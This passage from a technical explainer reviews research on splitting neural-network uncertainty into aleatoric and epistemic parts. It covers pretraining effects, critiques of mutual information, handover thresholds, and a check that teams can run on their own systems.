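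The best result came from ImageNet, where an ensemble of three networks trained from scratch had a correlation of 0.248. The table gives the size of each correlation.

| Estimate | Change | Ideal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | More label noise | 1 | 0.999 |
| Epistemic | More label noise | 0 | 0.015 |
| Epistemic | Less training data | 1 | 0.974 |
| Aleatoric | Less training data | 0 | 0.947 |

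The epistemic estimate passed both parts of the test. The aleatoric estimate followed label noise almost perfectly, but it also changed when the only change was missing data. The epistemic result depends on the measure used, since two other epistemic measures calculated from the same ensemble followed label noise with correlations of 0.69 and 0.64.

Another experiment shows that unfamiliar inputs can raise the aleatoric score. De Jong and colleagues left one class out of the training data and checked whether each estimate was higher for images of that class. The aleatoric estimate should do no better than chance (50%), because the network could not learn how noisy the new class is. With an ensemble on CIFAR-10, the aleatoric estimate ranked a new image above a familiar one 69% of the time, compared with 70% for the epistemic estimate.

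### Pretrained networks separate the sources worse

Many systems start from a network already trained on a large dataset, which saves time and labels. Toure and Stephens tested how this pretraining affects the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty by giving wrong labels to between 10% and 50% of the training images. They then divided the percentage change in the epistemic estimate by the percentage change in the aleatoric one. For example, if label noise raises the aleatoric estimate by 50% and the epistemic estimate by 1%, the ratio is 0.02. A ratio of 0 means that the noise doesn't change the epistemic estimate, and they treat anything above 0.3 as substantial contamination.

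The table gives the size of the ratio for mutual information on CIFAR-10, with a variational model.

| Wrong labels | Whole network trained | Pretrained network, only the final part trained |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.040 | 1.830 |
| 30% | 0.009 | 0.991 |
| 50% | 0.020 | 0.737 |

When they trained the whole network, the epistemic estimate barely changed with the noise. When they froze a pretrained network and trained only a new final part, the epistemic estimate changed by about the same percentage as the aleatoric estimate. Their own per-class version of the epistemic score had the same problem, with ratios between 0.76 and 1.97.

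De Jong and colleagues found a similar effect in an ensemble of three networks that started from the same pretrained weights. Its disentanglement error on CIFAR-10 was 0.545, compared with 0.332 for an ensemble trained from scratch. This is slightly worse than reporting the total uncertainty as both estimates. The pretrained ensemble's epistemic estimates were also much smaller than those of the ensemble trained from scratch, perhaps because networks with the same starting point have fewer ways to disagree.

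Pretraining cannot fully explain the correlation that Mucsányi and colleagues reported. Toure and Stephens suggest that it explains much of the correlation, since the benchmark's ImageNet models were pretrained. But according to de Jong and colleagues, the benchmark's CIFAR-10 models were trained from scratch, and most of their correlations were at least as high.

A designer can apply these results by checking how their system was built. The RETFound eye-screening models described earlier have a frozen pretrained network and a small trained final layer, the arrangement that did badly in these noise tests. Nobody ran the tests on the RETFound models, so their split may be better or worse than the table suggests.

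### What mutual information leaves out

Better training may reduce the leakage, but Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the entropy split would have problems even if it were calculated perfectly. They list properties that any sensible measure should have and show that entropy and mutual information violate some of them.

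The split violates the property that epistemic uncertainty should be highest when the system knows nothing. The earlier coin, for which every possible bias is equally likely, has a total uncertainty of 1 bit. The average entropy over those biases is 0.72 bits, so 72% of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric and only 28% as epistemic, although nobody has tossed the coin. A coin that has either two heads or two tails, with equal chances, has a full 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty, even though we know much more about it than about the first coin.

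Epistemic uncertainty should also stay the same if every prediction shifts by the same amount. Suppose two models give an obstacle probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60. The mutual information is 0.029 bits. If they give 0.80 and 1.00, they are still 0.20 apart, but the mutual information is 0.108 bits, nearly four times as much. It rises because seeing a clear road once would now rule out the second model. Mutual information is a sensible measure of what an observation would reveal, but a designer would be wrong to read it as the amount of disagreement between the models.

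Wimmer and colleagues also question whether the two parts should add up to the total. At the start of learning, the total and the epistemic part should arguably both be at their maximum. If both have the same maximum, the aleatoric part must be zero, even if the coin really is random. When mutual information is used to measure the epistemic part, the aleatoric part is above zero but may be far from its true value. For the first coin, the aleatoric estimate is 0.72 bits, while the true value is 1 bit if the coin is fair and 0 if it has two heads. Schweighofer and colleagues also note that the average entropy is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

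Their criticism also applies to total uncertainty, which is 1 bit for both a coin of unknown bias and a coin known to be fair. This isn't a problem for a single handover decision, because a bet on either coin is wrong half the time.

In three of the four cases Wimmer and colleagues tested, the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty started high and fell as they added training data, although the noise in the data had not changed. De Jong and colleagues found that the estimate usually rose with more data when they trained from scratch. It should have stayed level in both studies, and a designer cannot assume it will always be wrong in the same direction.

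How the separate predictions were produced also mattered. Wimmer and colleagues trained two kinds of model to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then showed them irregular polygons. Both parts of the uncertainty rose in an ensemble, but almost only the epistemic part rose in a Laplace approximation, which samples variations of one trained network. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that total uncertainty behaves fairly sensibly, while its division into two parts often looks implausible.

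### An estimate made from little data

Separating the two sources also requires predicting the effect of more training data, which is hard for a system that has little data. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues define the reducible part of the uncertainty as the current total minus what would remain after unlimited training data. They show that mutual information, which is only an estimate of this difference, can be a poor one.

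A fair coin illustrates the problem. A system starts by treating every bias as equally likely, tosses the coin once and gets heads. It now gives heads a probability of two thirds, which has an entropy of 0.918 bits. The average entropy over the biases it still considers possible is 0.721 bits, so it estimates that 0.197 bits are reducible. But with unlimited tosses it would learn that the coin is fair and become less certain about the next toss. The entropy would rise to 1 bit, so the true reduction is −0.082 bits.

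The estimate is still wrong when the true value is measured as regret, the extra loss from an inaccurate prediction. With a logarithmic penalty, predicting two thirds for a fair coin gives a regret of 0.085 bits per toss, less than half the estimated 0.197. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the estimate falls to about 0.007 bits and the true regret is zero, so the error almost disappears.

The error in this example comes from having too little data to predict what further data will show, not from a fault in the model or the arithmetic. Bickford Smith and colleagues simulated coins like this one with up to 1,000 tosses and found the same pattern, with the estimation error shrinking as the number of tosses grew. An epistemic trigger's score is therefore least reliable when data are scarce, and those are the cases the trigger is supposed to catch.

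Mutual information can still be useful for choosing which cases to label. In the same simulations, it estimated how much information the next observation would give about the model's parameters better than it estimated the long-run reduction in uncertainty. A team that labels a small batch and then retrains needs only the first estimate.

### The decision for which mutual information is right

Franc and Paplham reply that a measure can lack properties on Wimmer and colleagues' list and still be exactly right for a particular decision. Mutual information is the best possible score if the penalty is logarithmic and the system should hand over to a human whenever its expected regret is too high.

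For example, a system that predicts 50% for either of the two coins has an expected penalty of 1 bit per toss. Someone who knew the bias of the first coin would still have an average penalty of 0.72 bits, so the system's regret is 0.28 bits. Someone who knew whether the second coin had two heads or two tails would have no penalty, so the regret is 1 bit. Mutual information equals the regret in both cases. If the aim is to call a person who knows the coin, the second coin should take priority, even though the system is less ignorant about it.

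This result addresses the objection about properties but not the one about scarce data. The regret here is an average over the system's own beliefs, and after a single toss of a fair coin that average was 0.197 bits, while the true regret was 0.085. The result also depends on the penalty. If the penalty is the same for every wrong answer, the system needs the epistemic part of the error probability instead.

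Paplhám and colleagues compared estimates with true regret on photographs that many people had labeled, using the spread of human answers in place of the unknown true probabilities. Of the 14 methods they tested, some ranked near the top for one task, such as detecting unfamiliar images, and near the bottom for another, such as identifying regret. De Jong and colleagues caution that people may also disagree because an image is hard to read, so their answers are an imperfect substitute for the true probabilities. Even so, a good result at detecting new cameras is weak evidence that the same score will choose the right cases to hand to a person.

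### A wrong split at a threshold of 0.15

Input B, the unfamiliar shape, has an error probability of 0.30, of which 0.124 is aleatoric and 0.176 epistemic. Suppose the system wrongly counts 0.08 of the epistemic part as aleatoric. This could happen if the five models started from the same pretrained network and so disagreed less, giving 0.087, 0.087, 0.087, 0.62 and 0.62 instead of 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.72 and 0.72.

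| Score for B | Correct split | Wrong split | Handed over at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | 0.124 | 0.204 | Only with the wrong split |
| Epistemic | 0.176 | 0.096 | Only with the correct split |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.30 | Yes, with either |

An epistemic trigger now misses B. If a handover counts as 0.15 errors, each missed case adds 0.15 to the expected loss, so 1,000 missed cases add the equivalent of 150 errors. Total uncertainty stays the same because one part increases by as much as the other decreases.

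How much a wrong split between the two sources matters depends on how close the score is to the threshold. If the person does as well as anyone could from the same image, the epistemic threshold is 0.05, and B would still exceed it. Adding a surcharge for the epistemic part to the total brings back some of the risk. In the earlier example with a total of 0.14, the epistemic part was 0.048, and a surcharge of half that amount raised the score to 0.164. If the system counted only 0.018 as epistemic, the score would be 0.149 and the system would keep the case.

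Leakage in the other direction, from aleatoric to epistemic, causes needless handovers. If label noise made 0.16 of A's uncertainty look epistemic, an epistemic trigger would call a person for a familiar shadow. The handover would not help if that person saw only the same image.

Using the total protects against a wrong split but not against a total that is too low. Suppose all five models give a new kind of obstacle a probability of 0.02, when it is actually there half the time. The total is 0.02 and the epistemic part is zero, so neither trigger causes a handover. The eye-screening model that confidently called most diseased eyes healthy on an unfamiliar dataset failed in this way. De Jong and colleagues suggest this can happen when a network compresses new and familiar images into the same internal features, so its later layers cannot distinguish them. A separate score that measures distance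 from the training data may catch some of these cases, but it can miss them too if it uses the same compressed features.

### A check that a team can run

A team can repeat the two experiments of de Jong and colleagues on its own system before it relies on the split.

1. Set aside a test set with reliable labels and leave it unchanged throughout.
2. Train the system four times, with wrong labels on 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the training examples. Use the same method as for the real system, including any pretrained network.
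3. Restore the labels and train on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the examples, keeping the balance between classes. Train for more passes when there are fewer examples, so that the smaller versions learn them properly.
4. Each time, record the error rate on the test set and the averages of the total, the aleatoric part and the epistemic part.

With four settings per experiment, there are seven versions to train, because the version with no wrong labels is the same as the one with all the data. An ensemble of three therefore needs 21 networks. On CIFAR-10, four settings per experiment gave a disentanglement error within about 0.05 of the result from ten settings.

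The total should rise with the errors in both experiments. If it does not, the team should fix the total before looking at the split, because the handover trigger depends on it. Label noise should raise the aleatoric part and leave the epistemic part nearly level. If the epistemic part rises too, an epistemic trigger will hand over noisy but familiar cases, and a team that uses it to choose cases for labeling will waste some labels on them.

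Removing training data should raise the epistemic part and leave the aleatoric part unchanged. If the aleatoric part also rises, a high aleatoric score does not show that more data won't help, and the team should try labeling a few high-scoring cases before buying a new sensor.

The team should look at how much each part changes as well as at the correlations. An aleatoric score that rose steadily from 0.200 to 0.203 as data disappeared would have a correlation of nearly 1 with the errors, but the change would be too small to affect any handover or purchase. De Jong and colleagues also note that their test uses averages over a whole dataset. A split that passes may still be wrong for a single patient or stretch of road, so the result supports decisions about groups of cases more than decisions about individual cases.
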